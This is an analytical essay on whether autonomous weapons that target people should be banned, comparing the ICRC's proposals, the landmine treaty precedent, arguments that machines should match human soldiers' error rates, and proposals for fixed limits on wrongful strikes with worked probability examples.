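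States could keep all other AWS, within limits:

| What the ICRC would limit | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Targets | Only military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars |
| Area and duration | Confined, so that the user can foresee what the weapon will meet |
| Scale | A limited number of strikes |
| Surroundings | No civilians or civilian objects present |
| Supervision | A human able to intervene and deactivate the weapon, as far as feasible |
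| If nobody can intervene in time | A self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism, with self-deactivation as a backup |

A Harpy might satisfy these rules if its user limited it to a short flight over a small area without civilians. A system that targeted borrowed lorries would not, because lorries are not military objectives by nature. Taken literally, the rules would also prohibit burying an ordinary anti-vehicle mine under a public road, which current law often allows.

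The ICRC would thus rely on keeping civilians away as a safeguard for machines that target tanks, but not for machines that target people. This difference is defensible because few civilian objects resemble a tank, so the machine's target profile already excludes most of them, and keeping civilians away adds further protection. A profile that fits people in general excludes no civilians, so, as Article 36 observes, the commander could distinguish them from combatants only by controlling where the weapon operates. Keeping civilians out of the area would also not protect wounded soldiers.

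Stop Killer Robots' *Our policies* calls for a ban on systems that target humans "even when used with human control". Such control can mean that the user understands the machine and confines it to a certain time and place, without approving each strike. The campaign does not consider that enough when the targets are people.

In August 2026 the ICRC complained that the draft before the CCW group contained neither a ban on targeting people nor the limit to military objectives by nature. It also gave reasons for the ban that do not depend on how war is fought. Armed groups, criminals and terrorists might acquire such machines, and so might police forces, although human rights law allows police to use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Better sensors would not remove these concerns. A machine that reliably identified one kind of person might even appeal more to a government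 that wanted to attack such people. But the same concerns apply to remotely piloted drones, so they do not by themselves show why autonomous machines in particular should be banned.

### What the mine ban is a precedent for

The ICRC reads the mine ban as a precedent for treating people and objects differently. In its account, restrictions on mines failed, and most states then banned the mines that people trigger but not those that vehicles trigger. The ICRC groups this ban with other rules that protect people more strictly than objects. States have banned lasers designed to blind and have banned firing bullets that explode inside the body at people, yet armies still have lasers and explosive ammunition for use against equipment.

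In *Statement on International Humanitarian Law, CCW meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, delivered for Human Rights Watch, Bonnie Docherty argued that states should ban weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. She cited precedents in earlier weapons law. A 1907 convention allowed certain sea mines only if they became harmless within an hour of leaving the control of whoever laid them, and the Mine Ban Treaty exempts mines that an operator detonates. She also cited the bans on biological and chemical weapons, whose effects spread beyond anyone's control once released.

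Docherty's reading explains why a Claymore mine is lawful when a soldier triggers it and banned when a tripwire does. It does not explain why anti-vehicle mines stayed lawful, since no operator fires those either. The 1907 convention also let navies keep laying moored mines, provided that these became harmless if they broke loose, even though nobody controls what hits a moored mine. The rule that states adopted for landmines therefore depends on both the lack of human control and the fact that the target is a person. Docherty's reading would also support a different treaty from the one the campaign wants. It would cover uncontrolled weapons that target tanks, but it gives no reason to ban a controlled system that targets people. Human control has had wider support as a standard. Stop Killer Robots (2024) counted 36 submissions to the UN Secretary-General that favoured human control over AWS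 and 12 that mentioned a ban on targeting people.

Article 36's *Anti-vehicle mines, victim-activation and automated weapons* (2012) had already questioned whether civilians are safe from weapons that target objects. It argued that a victim-activated weapon can avoid harming civilians either because its trigger does not respond to them or because they never come near it. Weight is a very poor sign that a vehicle is military. Makers and armies had not made clear how likely a civilian engine was to set off even the more advanced anti-armour munitions that respond to heat. That left keeping civilians away, but fences and markings deteriorate in war. A mine that deactivates itself helps only if civilians stay away until it does.

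States in the CCW had nonetheless been willing to weigh the risk to civilians against military need, case by case. Article 36 warned that if it is acceptable to leave a mine that will destroy whichever vehicle comes along, so long as the expected civilian harm is proportionate, it is hard to object to a machine that drives around striking military and civilian vehicles at random on the same terms. The group did not go on to demand a ban on every weapon with a target profile. In the 2021 podcast, Moyes said that many such weapons were in use without distinct humanitarian concerns, though Minor pointed out that missile defences had hit civilian aircraft by mistake. Article 36's 2012 argument still shows why a ban on targeting people would need to come with something like the ICRC's limits on everything else.

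Landmines are an awkward model for AWS in one respect, because they are physical objects, whereas Article 36 (2024) urged states to think of AWS as systems or processes. A soldier might approve each of a drone's strikes one day and leave the choice to its software the next, with no visible change to the drone. The ICRC's draft therefore covers systems "designed or used" to target people. A state checking compliance would need to know how another army was using its drones.

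A ban on these machines would also come earlier in their use than the mine ban did. The ICRC (2026) called for early action, citing the ban on blinding lasers, which states agreed before those weapons had spread. Stop Killer Robots similarly argued in 2021 that a ban would be little burden to most armies, because they were not making extensive use of such systems against people. But the mine ban rested on hospital records and a study of 26 conflicts. States that act early lack that kind of evidence and have to rely more on forecasts of what the machines will do.

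### Whether learned classifiers escape the argument

The ICRC's remark about formulae fits a pressure mine, for which an engineer chooses the triggering pressure, but nobody writes the rule for a learned classifier. Engineers give the software many labelled images, and it adjusts its internal values until its answers mostly agree with the labels. Software can recognise faces even though people cannot state the rule they use to recognise them, so the lack of a formula for surrender does not show that a machine could never learn to detect it. The legal scholar Diego Mauri, whom Sari cites, says that the argument from context "proves too much" and is ultimately an objection to the technology, one that machine learning may overcome.

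Defenders of the ban can reply that a classifier learns whatever features happen to accompany a label, and these may differ from the ones that matter in law. Sari agrees that the classifier's reliability then depends on how closely the features it learns correlate with the legally relevant ones. The correlation might be close for surrender but absent for the thief, because if the thief's purpose leaves no trace in the footage, the software has nothing to learn from. A soldier watching the same footage would know no more, but could wait, call out or radio the base.

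Sari argues that a machine that holds fire whenever its confidence falls below a set level gives effect to the presumption of civilian status. This works only if the confidence is about whether the person is a civilian. A classifier may identify a man with a rifle at 99% confidence and still provide little evidence about whether he is a fighter, a thief or a farmer guarding his animals. Maya Brehm similarly argues in a 2019 note for Article 36 that detecting a firearm would not make its holder a valid target, even if combined with data on clothing, gestures and location.

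Learned profiles are also hard to inspect. Moyes warned that nobody may be able to say which features trigger recognition, and that a classifier may mistake things for targets that look nothing like targets to a human. A commander could then hardly foresee what would trigger the weapon. The ICRC lists machine learning among the features likely to make an AWS unpredictable, which would bring the weapon under its other proposed prohibition, on unpredictable weapons. A designer who chose a learned profile because hand-written ones are too crude would therefore end up with one that is too obscure.

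An army might be able to meet the ICRC's concern, much of which is with software that keeps changing after activation, by freezing the software before use. Its engineers might then know how often the classifier errs in given conditions, even if they couldn't explain any single answer. This may not satisfy the ICRC, because its draft would require explanation as well as prediction. But a rule that strict would also exclude learned classifiers that recognise tanks, so it would ban a technique without giving people any special protection.

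Brehm calls a machine that reliably recognises civilians and the wounded an "imaginary techno-fix", and argues that disarmament policy should not wait for it. Delegates in Oslo seem to have treated Australia's combatant-only mine similarly. That may be a good reason to legislate for the machines that exist, but it leaves open what states should do if someone builds a machine that can reliably make these distinctions.

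### Soldiers inside vehicles

Under the ICRC's proposal, a machine could lawfully destroy a tank with its crew inside, but could not target a crew member who had climbed out. Stop Killer Robots acknowledges that vehicles may contain people, but would not necessarily ban machines that attack vehicles, because the target profiles these machines use are not designed to represent people. It would require meaningful human control over them. Moyes likewise separates profiling people as targets from harming them as a result of an attack. The distinction has a legal basis, since a tank is a military objective whatever its driver's motives are.

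The argument from changing status still applies to the crew of a tank. A crew that is unconscious or trying to surrender may be in a vehicle with the same heat signature as before. The ICRC argues for allowing attacks on tanks because they are unlikely to turn out to be civilian objects, but this does not address the condition of the people inside. Supporters of the ICRC's position could answer that a crew able to leave the vehicle would gain protection by doing so, because no machine could then lawfully select them, though this would not help an unconscious crew.

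A ban on machines that target people is harder to apply to machines that target weapons people carry or stand beside. The ICRC counts enemy weapons among military objectives by nature, so a designer might claim that a drone was hunting rifles. The ICRC's draft would probably still cover that drone, since a rifle moving at walking pace in effect represents a person. Brehm describes a 2019 German army paper that would have left weapons with several purposes outside a ban, an exception much like the one the mine treaty's drafters removed when they deleted "primarily". A drone that hunted mortars would be harder to classify. It would find mortars whether or not anyone was near them, but most mortars in action would have a crew beside them.

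## The case for requiring machines to match human soldiers

A ban on machines that target people would rule out even a machine that made fewer mistakes than the soldiers it replaced. Some roboticists and lawyers think such a ban would lead to more civilian deaths. They favour a comparative threshold, under which an army may delegate a task to a machine once the machine makes no more wrongful strikes than the people who would otherwise do it. If a patrol in the valley would wrongly shoot four civilians over a summer and the drone would wrongly shoot three, the army may send the drone.

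The American roboticist Ronald Arkin gave the argument its best-known form in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). He expected machines to behave better than soldiers in war, though not perfectly, and gave six reasons. A machine need not protect itself, so it can hold fire when a target is uncertain. It can carry sensors that are better than human eyes and ears. It feels no anger or fear. It need not share the human tendency to interpret new information to fit prior expectations, as the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* may have done when they shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. It can combine reports from many sources faster than a person can. It could also watch the soldiers beside it and report their crimes, although an unarmed camera could do the same.

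As evidence of human failings, Arkin cited a 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10% said they had mistreated civilians, and 17% agreed with treating all civilians as insurgents. Asked about a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person, 45% of the soldiers and 60% of the marines did not agree that they would report it. These answers are alarming, but they concern cruelty more than the ability to recognise civilians. The mistreatment consisted of hitting or kicking people or needlessly damaging property, and troops who do these things usually know that their victims are civilians.

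In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), Arkin wrote that machines would reach this standard "not soon and not easily", and expected them to do so in narrow situations in wars between states, not in counterinsurgency. He supported a moratorium in the meantime, but thought armies might have a moral duty to use machines that outperformed soldiers. David Deptula similarly argues in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* that responsible design could make the use of force more ethical and that a ban would be counterproductive.

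### The soldier in the comparison

Human Rights Watch has imagined two children playing with toy guns near a soldier while their frightened mother runs after them. A person would recognise fear and play, the group argued, whereas a machine might register two armed people and a third running towards it. The lawyer Kevin Jon Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), replies with a version in which the soldier is a new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours and has recently seen a close friend die, and the children are fifteen-year-old boys. He argues that critics compare machines with a soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and never panics, and that no such soldier exists.

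Heller also thinks the law requires less judgement of people's intentions than critics suppose. An enemy in uniform is a lawful target whatever he is thinking, and surrender consists of recognised acts, such as laying down arms and raising hands. He concedes that a person might do better than a machine if the toy guns looked real and the mother shouted nothing that revealed they were toys. But if a machine spared more civilians overall, Heller argues, Additional Protocol I would oblige states to use it, because the protocol requires them to take constant care to spare civilians.

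This corrects one bias but risks another. Heller compares soldiers as psychologists have observed them with machines that engineers have yet to build, since he concludes that it is "only a matter of time" before machines comply better. Machines do not get tired, but mud can cover their lenses, and they can encounter kinds of people who were missing from their training images. A fair comparison would judge both recruits and machines under difficult field conditions.

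Trabucco and Heller, in *Beyond the Ban* (2022), propose comparing machines and soldiers task by task. Researchers would list the tasks that a lawful decision requires, find out how well machines and soldiers do each one now, estimate how far each could improve, and identify which situations favour machines and which favour soldiers. In one of their scenarios, an attacker finds a parked truck. To spare it, the attacker must recognise that it is a vehicle, that it is a truck and not a tank, that it is civilian, and that it carries building supplies and not ammunition. In another, women are cutting grass where the enemy has attacked before. The attacker must recognise ordinary clothing, notice that nobody wears military insignia, see that the women are not digging a fighting position, and tell their metal sickles from rifles.

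Trabucco and Heller do not claim to know whether machines or soldiers would do better. They expect machines to benefit from never tiring and from not assuming that anyone in a combat zone is an enemy, but they acknowledge that machine judgement lags behind machine vision. Where a machine cannot judge, they would restrict it to categories of unquestionably lawful targets. These categories would be fairly close to the ICRC's list of tanks, warships and radars, though they might also include soldiers in uniform.

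M. L. Cummings, in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), sorted attacks by their uncertainty. The American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 should have been a low-uncertainty attack, because the intended target was known and did not move. American pilots faced much more uncertainty in 1994, when they shot down two of their own army's helicopters over Iraq. People got both wrong, but Cummings judged that only the second kind of decision was still beyond autonomous weapons.

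### How often soldiers get it wrong

The example of the women cutting grass comes from a real attack, which Larry Lewis describes in *Redefining Human Control* (2018), a study published by CNA, an American non-profit that analyses military operations. In May 2011, US soldiers at an observation post in Kunar, Afghanistan, saw a group on a ridge who seemed to be digging and moving rocks. The enemy had attacked the soldiers every day of the previous week. The soldiers saw no headscarves, so they took the group for men, and they thought one was carrying a weapon. They opened fire, killing one girl and wounding four, all aged between 6 and 17. The girls had been using their headscarves to carry the grass.

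CNA attributes about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification, in which soldiers target civilians they mistake for fighters. The legal scholar Gregory McNeal, whom Heller cites, put the share at 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. CNA does not state how many incidents its figure is based on. More importantly, both figures are shares of the harm, not error rates. If soldiers wrongly shot 50 people, misidentification could account for half of all civilian casualties whether they had met 200 suspicious-looking civilians or 20,000. Setting a comparative threshold requires knowing how often soldiers correctly held fire, which armies rarely record.

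Friendly-fire figures have the same weakness. Trabucco and Heller report that friendly fire caused 24% of American casualties in the 1991 Gulf War and destroyed 27 of the 35 tanks and fighting vehicles the Americans lost. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to CNA, it caused 19 of 109 American casualties. These shares are high partly because the enemy did so little damage. Still, soldiers mistook their own side's tanks for the enemy's even though they knew what those tanks looked like and badly wanted to avoid hitting them, which suggests that soldiers would also have trouble telling farmers from guerrillas.

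Distance and time do not always help. In August 2021 an American drone strike on a car in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. According to a press report that Heller cites, the general who investigated blamed confirmation bias. The military expected a suicide attack from that place in a car of that make and model, and the operators discounted the people they saw moving around the compound. In Uruzgan province in February 2010, a drone crew watched a group of vehicles for about three and a half hours. Analysts watching the same video told the crew that children were present, but the crew did not tell the troops on the ground. The troops called in helicopters, which caused 23 civilian casualties.

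Laboratory studies can produce actual error rates, because the experimenters know what each target is holding. Heller collects several:

| Who took part | What the researchers did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Police officers | Made some of them anxious, then had them face suspects who were either armed or surrendering | Wrong decisions almost doubled, to nearly 20% |
| US military cadets | Showed a man's face, then briefly a man with a gun or a tool | More cadets mistook tools for guns after a Middle Eastern face with traditional clothing |
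| Soldiers | Gave them 49 minutes of demanding mental work before a shooting test | They were 16% more likely to shoot in error |
| Norwegian cadets | Deprived them of sleep, then ordered them to shoot at people they could not identify as combatants | 59% were willing to obey |

These tests leave out much of what a patrol can do, such as waiting, shouting or asking a local policeman, so they may exaggerate human error. They may also understate it, because nobody was trying to kill the participants. Neither the field data nor the laboratory tests yet provide a reliable figure for how often soldiers in a given kind of fighting strike the wrong person, and the comparative threshold cannot be applied to a machine without one.

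Any such figure would also go out of date. After an incident at Bala Balouk in May 2009 killed at least 26 civilians, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan changed how it planned operations. Its planners studied what normal life looked like in an area before sending troops, and placed snipers in advance to reduce the need for artillery and bombs. CNA reports that the force then caused fewer civilian casualties with no apparent harm to its missions. Heller argues that training does little to remove individual biases, and he may be right, since the improvement here came from making decisions before the fighting instead of during it. A machine that matched the soldiers of 2008 could have been worse than those of 2011, so states would have to keep raising the threshold as their armies improved.

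### Which human?

Matching a human could mean several things. Heller usually writes of human soldiers in general. Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, two critics he quotes, specify a "competent and conscientious human soldier". Lawyers who ask whether the expected civilian harm was excessive often refer to a reasonable commander. An army could also compare the machine with a person who has the same sensors.

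Suppose an army tests all of these against 1,000 enemy fighters and 1,000 civilians who look somewhat suspicious. Each strikes 900 of the fighters, so none of them avoids striking civilians just by holding fire more often. The drone strikes 30 of the civilians.

| Who decides | Civilians wrongly struck | Does the drone match them with 30? |
|---|---|---|
| Average soldier on the ground | 40 | Yes |
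| Best-trained soldier on the ground | 28 | No |
| Reasonable commander, as a panel of senior officers judges it | 20 | No |
| Remote operator with the drone's cameras and classifier | 10 | No |

The drone does better than the average soldier, but only because of its cameras and because nobody on board can get hurt. A remote operator has the same advantages and makes only 10 wrongful strikes. Replacing the operator with software adds 20 more, an increase that an army would not see if it compared the drone only with its infantry.

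In practice the operator might do much worse. CNA reports that for a time in Afghanistan, drones caused civilian casualty incidents at ten times the rate of manned aircraft, which it attributes to complicated command arrangements and poor information sharing. Heller cites evidence that people trust a machine more, and check it less, the more reliable it seems. In Iraq in 2003, the software of a Patriot air-defence battery classified an American fighter jet as a ballistic missile. The operator switched the battery to its firing mode without checking the track, and it shot the jet down and killed the pilot. An operator who approved everything the drone's classifier suggested would wrongly strike the same 30 people as the drone acting alone. Experience may not help either. In one simulation that Heller describes, experienced naval air-defence officers were as biased as trainees.

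The sensible comparison is between the drone and what the army would do without it. If a remote operator is available, the drone should have to match the operator. If the enemy is jamming the radio link, the army might instead send an infantry patrol or fire artillery. It might also not attack at all, in which case it would make no wrongful strikes, and the drone could at best equal that.

### When fewer errors do more harm

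If cheap machines lead an army to attack more often, total harm can rise even when the error rate falls. Suppose soldiers carry out 100 strikes a month, of which 10 are wrongful. The army then replaces them with drones that carry out 1,000 strikes a month, of which 40 are wrongful. The error rate falls from 10% to 4%, but four times as many innocent people come under attack. Total harm grows whenever the number of strikes rises by a larger factor than the error rate falls. In this example, that happens above 250 strikes a month.

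Read literally, the comparative threshold would forbid these drones, because they make more wrongful strikes in total than the soldiers they replaced. But a test before use can at best establish the rate of wrongful strikes, and the total also depends on how many drones the army later buys. States could add a cap on the number of strikes, as the ICRC proposes for machines that target objects. Defenders of the drones could also point out that some of the extra strikes might replace shelling, which would do more harm.

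Heller accepts a related objection, that governments will find it easier to go to war if machines reduce casualties among both soldiers and civilians. He calls this the most persuasive argument against autonomous weapons, but notes that most weapons of the past century had the same effect. That is a fair reply to anyone who singles out autonomous weapons, but it doesn't justify excluding the victims of the extra wars from the casualty count.

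Many machines may also make the same error at once. Imagine that a thousand soldiers each meet a girl with a sickle, and that each has an independent 1% chance of mistaking it for a rifle. About ten girls will die, and very rarely more than twenty. Now replace the soldiers with a thousand drones that all run the same software, with a 1% chance that the software misreads sickles. The expected number of deaths is still ten, but either no girls will die or all thousand will. A threshold based on averages treats these two cases as equal.

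Soldiers' mistakes are not fully independent either, because soldiers share stereotypes, as the cadets in the experiment did, and hear the same briefings. A shared fault in software is also easier to correct once found, because engineers can update every drone, while armies can be slower to change. From 2005, US forces in Iraq developed better ways to avoid shooting civilians at checkpoints and near convoys, but according to CNA they did not carry these over to Afghanistan, where they faced the same problem. CNA proposes introducing autonomous weapons first in settings where targets are easy to distinguish. This would expose some shared faults with less risk to civilians, but a trial at sea would not reveal errors involving sickles.

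A machine can also do better than soldiers on average but worse for one group. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 civilians in the invented test are herders who carry rifles to protect their animals. The average soldier wrongly strikes 4% of the herders and 4% of everyone else, or 4 herders and 36 others. The drone wrongly strikes 12 herders and 18 others. It strikes fewer civilians in total, 30 compared with the soldier's 40, but three times as many herders. States could require a machine to match soldiers for each group separately, a test this drone would fail.

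The objection also applies in part to humans, because bias affects their judgment. In a 2002 experiment that Heller describes, Joshua Correll and colleagues showed people brief glimpses of Black and white men holding guns or household objects. Participants needed less certainty that a man was armed before deciding to shoot if he was Black. The philosopher Nathan Wood, in *The Problem with Killer Robots*, warns that machines can pick up such biases from the people who train them, but adds that engineers can look for and reduce them. For example, they can test a classifier on thousands of pictures of herders, but only if someone realizes that it might misidentify them.

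Arkin's first reason partly answers all of these objections. Because a machine need not fire in self-defence, its makers can require more certainty before it fires, which should reduce wrongful strikes of every kind. Wood adds that if a machine cannot tell whether a young man is cleaning a rifle or preparing to use it, it can move closer to look and listen, which no army could reasonably expect of a soldier. The soldiers in Kunar fired because they thought an attack on them was imminent, whereas a machine on that ridge could have waited for the first shot.

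However, this advantage comes from having nobody on board, so a remotely piloted machine has it too. It also shrinks when a machine is protecting people. The drone crews over Kabul and Uruzgan were in no danger, but the attacks went ahead because people believed that others were in danger. Arkin would not welcome Wood's conclusion that if machines can aim so well and take such risks, they should seldom need to kill anyone, and lethal versions would then violate the rule against causing unnecessary suffering.

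### Mines and the sentries they replaced

A mine on ground that civilians use does worse than even a poor sentry, who can at least let a child pass. Requiring machines to match human soldiers would therefore have ruled out most of the mines that injured the people treated in the ICRC's hospitals.

Requiring machines to match human soldiers would have allowed some mines that the treaty bans. If no civilians entered the mined strip in Korea, as Clinton maintained, mines there caused no more wrongful strikes than sentries would have. Australia's combatant-only mine would also have passed. The mines of an armed group whose own members often shot civilians might have passed too, since the group could claim that a mine would do no worse. A threshold that depends on the people being replaced is lowest for the worst armies, which is a good reason to use Amoroso and Tamburrini's conscientious soldier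 as the standard instead.

The threshold would also have ruled out some weapons that the treaty left lawful, such as anti-tank mines, which Arkin counts among the autonomous systems already in use. A soldier watching the road in Mozambique in 1993 would presumably have let the trailer carrying 18 people pass.

Trabucco and Heller consider the mine ban a weak precedent for another reason. They write that nearly every state that had produced, traded or used anti-personnel mines either stayed out of the treaty or rejected a categorical ban. They overstate the case, since Australia had laid mines in Vietnam and still joined. Their own approach would have been hard to apply to mines, because someone would have had to compare each minefield with what soldiers would have done in its place, and many of the armies in the ICRC's 26 conflicts did not even record where their mines were.

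## The case for a fixed limit on wrongful strikes

Under a fixed limit, states would agree how often a weapon may strike protected people, or how probable it must be that a target is lawful before each strike, and the same figure would bind every army. A standard based on comparison with soldiers becomes easier to meet when the soldiers are careless, but a fixed limit would not. If the limit were one wrongful strike in 100, a drone that made three in 100 would fail, even where the infantry made ten. Philosophers and lawyers have so far done more to develop the reasoning for such a limit than to work out the figure.

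### Tolerable failure

Engineers build things that they expect to fail occasionally. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) define a system's tolerance level as how reliable it ought to be. A bridge, for example, might have to carry vehicles of up to five tons and withstand any ordinary flood. If a once-in-300-years flood brings it down, people may die without anyone being to blame, because the money for a stronger bridge would have done more good elsewhere.

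Suppose a regulator decides that an anti-malaria drug may cause hallucinations in no more than 1 in 1,000 people who take it. One hallucinating patient does not show whether the drug meets that standard, so the regulator has to count cases among everyone who took it. Simpson and Müller would have governments license armed machines in the same way, after thorough testing, with a tolerance level for failures. Engineers would have to build machines that met this level, and commanders would have to use them only in the conditions it assumed. If everyone did so, and the level allowed for attacks on one non-combatant per 100 combatants, nobody would be to blame for that non-combatant's death.

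The family of a dead farmer might answer that a bridge is a bad comparison, because drivers choose to cross it and benefit from it. The people of the valley never agreed to the drone, and the army sent it partly to keep its own soldiers out of danger. If the army is shifting risk from its soldiers to foreign civilians, perhaps the only fair tolerance level is zero.

Simpson and Müller reply with an example adapted from the philosopher James Lenman. Each of 20 million people runs a 1 in 500,000 risk of dying, so 40 deaths are likely. One government policy would cut the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million of them but raise it to 1 in 100,000 for the remaining million. Expected deaths would fall to 11, but a million people would be in five times as much danger for the sake of the rest. A second policy would remove the risk for 10 million people and halve it for the other 10 million. Expected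 deaths would fall to 10 and everyone would be safer, though some would gain more than others. Simpson and Müller welcome the second policy despite this inequality, and think armed machines can be like it. Soldiers escape all the risk, and civilians escape some of it, provided that the machines endanger civilians less than an all-human army would have.

They therefore set two conditions and apply whichever is stricter. The risk to civilians must be lower than the risk all-human armies would impose, and as low as technologically feasible. Neither condition is a fixed number, since one depends on how well soldiers behave and the other on what engineers can build. A government that licensed machines on these terms would still have to set a figure and tighten it as the technology improved.

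The argument also requires every civilian's risk to fall, and a lower average doesn't guarantee that. In the earlier invented test, the drone struck fewer civilians overall than the average soldier did, but three times as many herders. The herders are in the same position as Lenman's unlucky million. To be fair in Simpson and Müller's sense, a limit would have to hold for herders as well as for civilians in general.

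### From relative cost to required certainty

A simple calculation leads from a judgement about costs to a figure. Let the cost of sparing a lawful target be 1, and let a wrongful killing be *k* times as bad. If the probability that the target is lawful is *p*, then striking has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *k*, because the strike is wrongful with probability 1 − *p*. Holding fire has an expected cost of *p*. Striking is the less costly choice only when *p* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *k*, which rearranges to:

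*p* > *k* / (*k* + 1)

| How many times as bad a wrongful killing is (*k*) | Required probability that the target is lawful | Wrongful strikes if every strike only just qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 in 2 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 1 in 11 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1 in 101 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 1 in 1,001 |

Simpson and Müller's illustration of one non-combatant per 100 combatants corresponds to a *k* of 100. But requiring a given probability for every strike is stricter than requiring it on average. Suppose a drone makes 95 strikes on people who are certainly fighters and five on people who are only 80% likely to be. Its average probability of being right is 99%, but a rule requiring 99% for each strike would have forbidden the last five.

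The value of *k* also depends on the circumstances. Sparing a fighter who is about to fire into a crowd is far worse than sparing one who is asleep. The formula also includes only two choices, striking now or letting the target go, so it understates how certain a machine must be if it can wait and look again.

In practice, the army that launches the drone chooses *k*, and the people with most at stake have no say. A herder in the valley would set it very high. A soldier would set it lower, because a fighter who is spared may shoot his friends tomorrow. The army may care less about the other side's civilians than about its own. A treaty could take the choice away from individual armies, but its negotiators would then have to formally accept a rate of wrongful killing. Anyone who shares the ICRC's view that numbers cannot capture these judgements would object to setting a number at all.

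But an army that declines to name *k* still implicitly assigns it a value. If it fires at people who are 90% likely to be fighters, it is acting as if a wrongful killing were at most nine times as bad as letting a fighter go.

Lazar (2017), in *Risky Killing*, draws a moral conclusion from a similar inference. A demolition worker blows up a building and kills a man trapped inside. In one version the worker had good reason to think the building was empty, and the chance that someone was inside was 0.01. In the other the worker had heard a voice, which might have been a television, and the chance was 0.8. Going ahead at 0.8 implies that avoiding an innocent death is worth at most 1.25 times the profit from the demolition. At 0.01 it could be worth up to 100 times the profit. (These figures differ a little from the formula's because the profit is certain, whereas a strike gains something only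 if the target really is a fighter.)

Lazar argues that the killing at 0.8 wrongs the victim more gravely, although the victim dies in both cases, because it shows more disrespect and makes the victim's survival depend more on luck. If that is right, an army that sets a low threshold in a drone's software wrongs more people than those the drone kills by mistake. It makes everyone in the valley less secure, because it has committed itself in advance to killing any of them on weak evidence.

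### How sure soldiers must be

Legal and moral writing on certainty mostly concerns human soldiers. Haque (2012), in *Killing in the Fog of War*, criticises leading states and scholars for letting the required certainty vary with the balance of military and humanitarian considerations. This is dangerous, as an example using the formula shows. Suppose that letting one fighter escape would probably lead to the deaths of four soldiers, and that a commander counts every life equally. Then *k* is a quarter and the required probability is 0.2, so the commander could deliberately kill someone who was 80% likely to be a civilian.

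Haque rules this out because killing is morally worse than letting die. Soldiers may never intentionally kill someone whom they do not reasonably believe to be a combatant. Above that minimum, the certainty they need depends on the consequences of a mistake. For targeted killings of people who pose no immediate threat, they nearly always need conclusive reason to believe the target is a combatant. Soldiers must accept whatever risk it takes to become that certain, or hold their fire. A drone has no life to risk, so its users would seldom have an excuse for firing before they are that certain.

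*Deontological Distinction in War* (2019), a reply to Haque, would set the minimum at a preponderance of the evidence, so that the target must be more likely than not to be a combatant. It objects to basing the rule on beliefs, and a rule based on evidence is easier to apply to a machine, which may have no beliefs. But this is the threshold for a *k* of 1, and it would allow almost half of all strikes to be wrongful. That would be a strange standard for licensing a machine that an army means to use thousands of times, even if it may be defensible for one soldier who has to decide in a second.

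Corn (2012), in *Targeting, Command Judgment, and a Proposed Quantum of Information Component*, proposes that the standard depend on the target. Corn, a former US Army officer and legal adviser, borrows from American law on police searches, which requires more evidence for a more intrusive search.

| Proposed target | Information the commander would need |
|---|---|
| Military personnel, equipment or facilities where there are few civilians | Some specific fact, combined with instinct based on experience |
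| Property or a place presumed civilian | A fair probability that it is a military objective |
| A person presumed civilian in an area of active combat | Enough to make it more likely than not that the person is taking a direct part in hostilities |
| A person presumed civilian outside the conflict area | Clear and convincing information that the person belongs to an enemy force |

Corn considers requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt for people far from the fighting, but thinks that standard is too judicial and too vague. Of the standards in the table, only "more likely than not" translates directly into a number, and an engineer could hardly program the "instinct" in the first row. That row also assumes that the targets are clearly enemy soldiers, whom a commander may attack on slight information. A drone watching a man in ordinary clothes on a hillside still has to find out whether he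 is a soldier. Corn wants the lowest standard to be lenient enough for artillery to shell places where the enemy's habits suggest that troops will gather, even if nobody has seen them there.

Other writers doubt that a threshold is the right device. Lazar, in *In dubious battle*, considers a standard equivalent to the one for criminal punishment, finds the obstacles to it insurmountable, and sees more promise in combining the ethics of killing with decision theory. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, also object to setting one particular threshold of certainty, because they think armies don't select targets that way. Many of these writers therefore favour a standard that varies with the stakes. The best defence of a fixed standard is probably that an outsider can check whether a machine meets a published figure, but can hardly check whether each commander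 weighed the stakes honestly.

### The legal rule on doubt

Additional Protocol I presumes that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, but it does not specify how much doubt is needed. If any doubt at all counted, soldiers would need complete certainty and could almost never fire. If the presumption applied only when the evidence was evenly balanced, a probability slightly above 0.5 that the target is a combatant would be enough to fire. The rule is compatible with any *k* from 1 upwards. According to the ICRC's commentary on the similar rule for buildings, which Corn quotes, soldiers may not attack a civilian building, even close to the fighting, unless it is "certain" that it holds enemy combatants or military objects. Corn points out that the commentary does not explain what information would make anyone certain.

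Until July 2023, the US Department of Defense denied in its *Law of War Manual* that customary law contained any such presumption. Leading experts had called this a "clear error", according to the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a series of posts from the US Military Academy at West Point. The department then reversed its position. Commanders must now presume that a person or object is protected unless the available information indicates a military objective, and the department calls this a legal duty.

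The revised manual expressly does not require a "fixed standard of evidence or proof". Commanders must judge in good faith and may not attack on mere speculation. What is reasonable depends on the time and resources they have, the risk to civilians from a mistake, the risk to friendly forces and the expected military advantage. In terms of the formula, the manual leaves each commander to set *k* according to these circumstances. This is close to the balancing that Haque argues against, and nothing in the list prevents *k* from falling below 1.

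Corn, writing in the same Lieber Institute series, compares the change to telling a jury to presume a defendant innocent without telling it what would prove guilt. Corn finds it unclear whether the manual requires good faith, which normally means an honest belief, or reasonableness, which depends on the facts. Human commanders can act despite that ambiguity, but software that converts a confidence score into a decision to fire needs a cut-off, and a manufacturer or a weapons officer will set one if the law does not.

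A presumption also needs an institution to support it. Rose and Allam (2026), in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, report that the Pentagon has gutted its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response programme, and that US forces have killed hundreds of non-combatants since.

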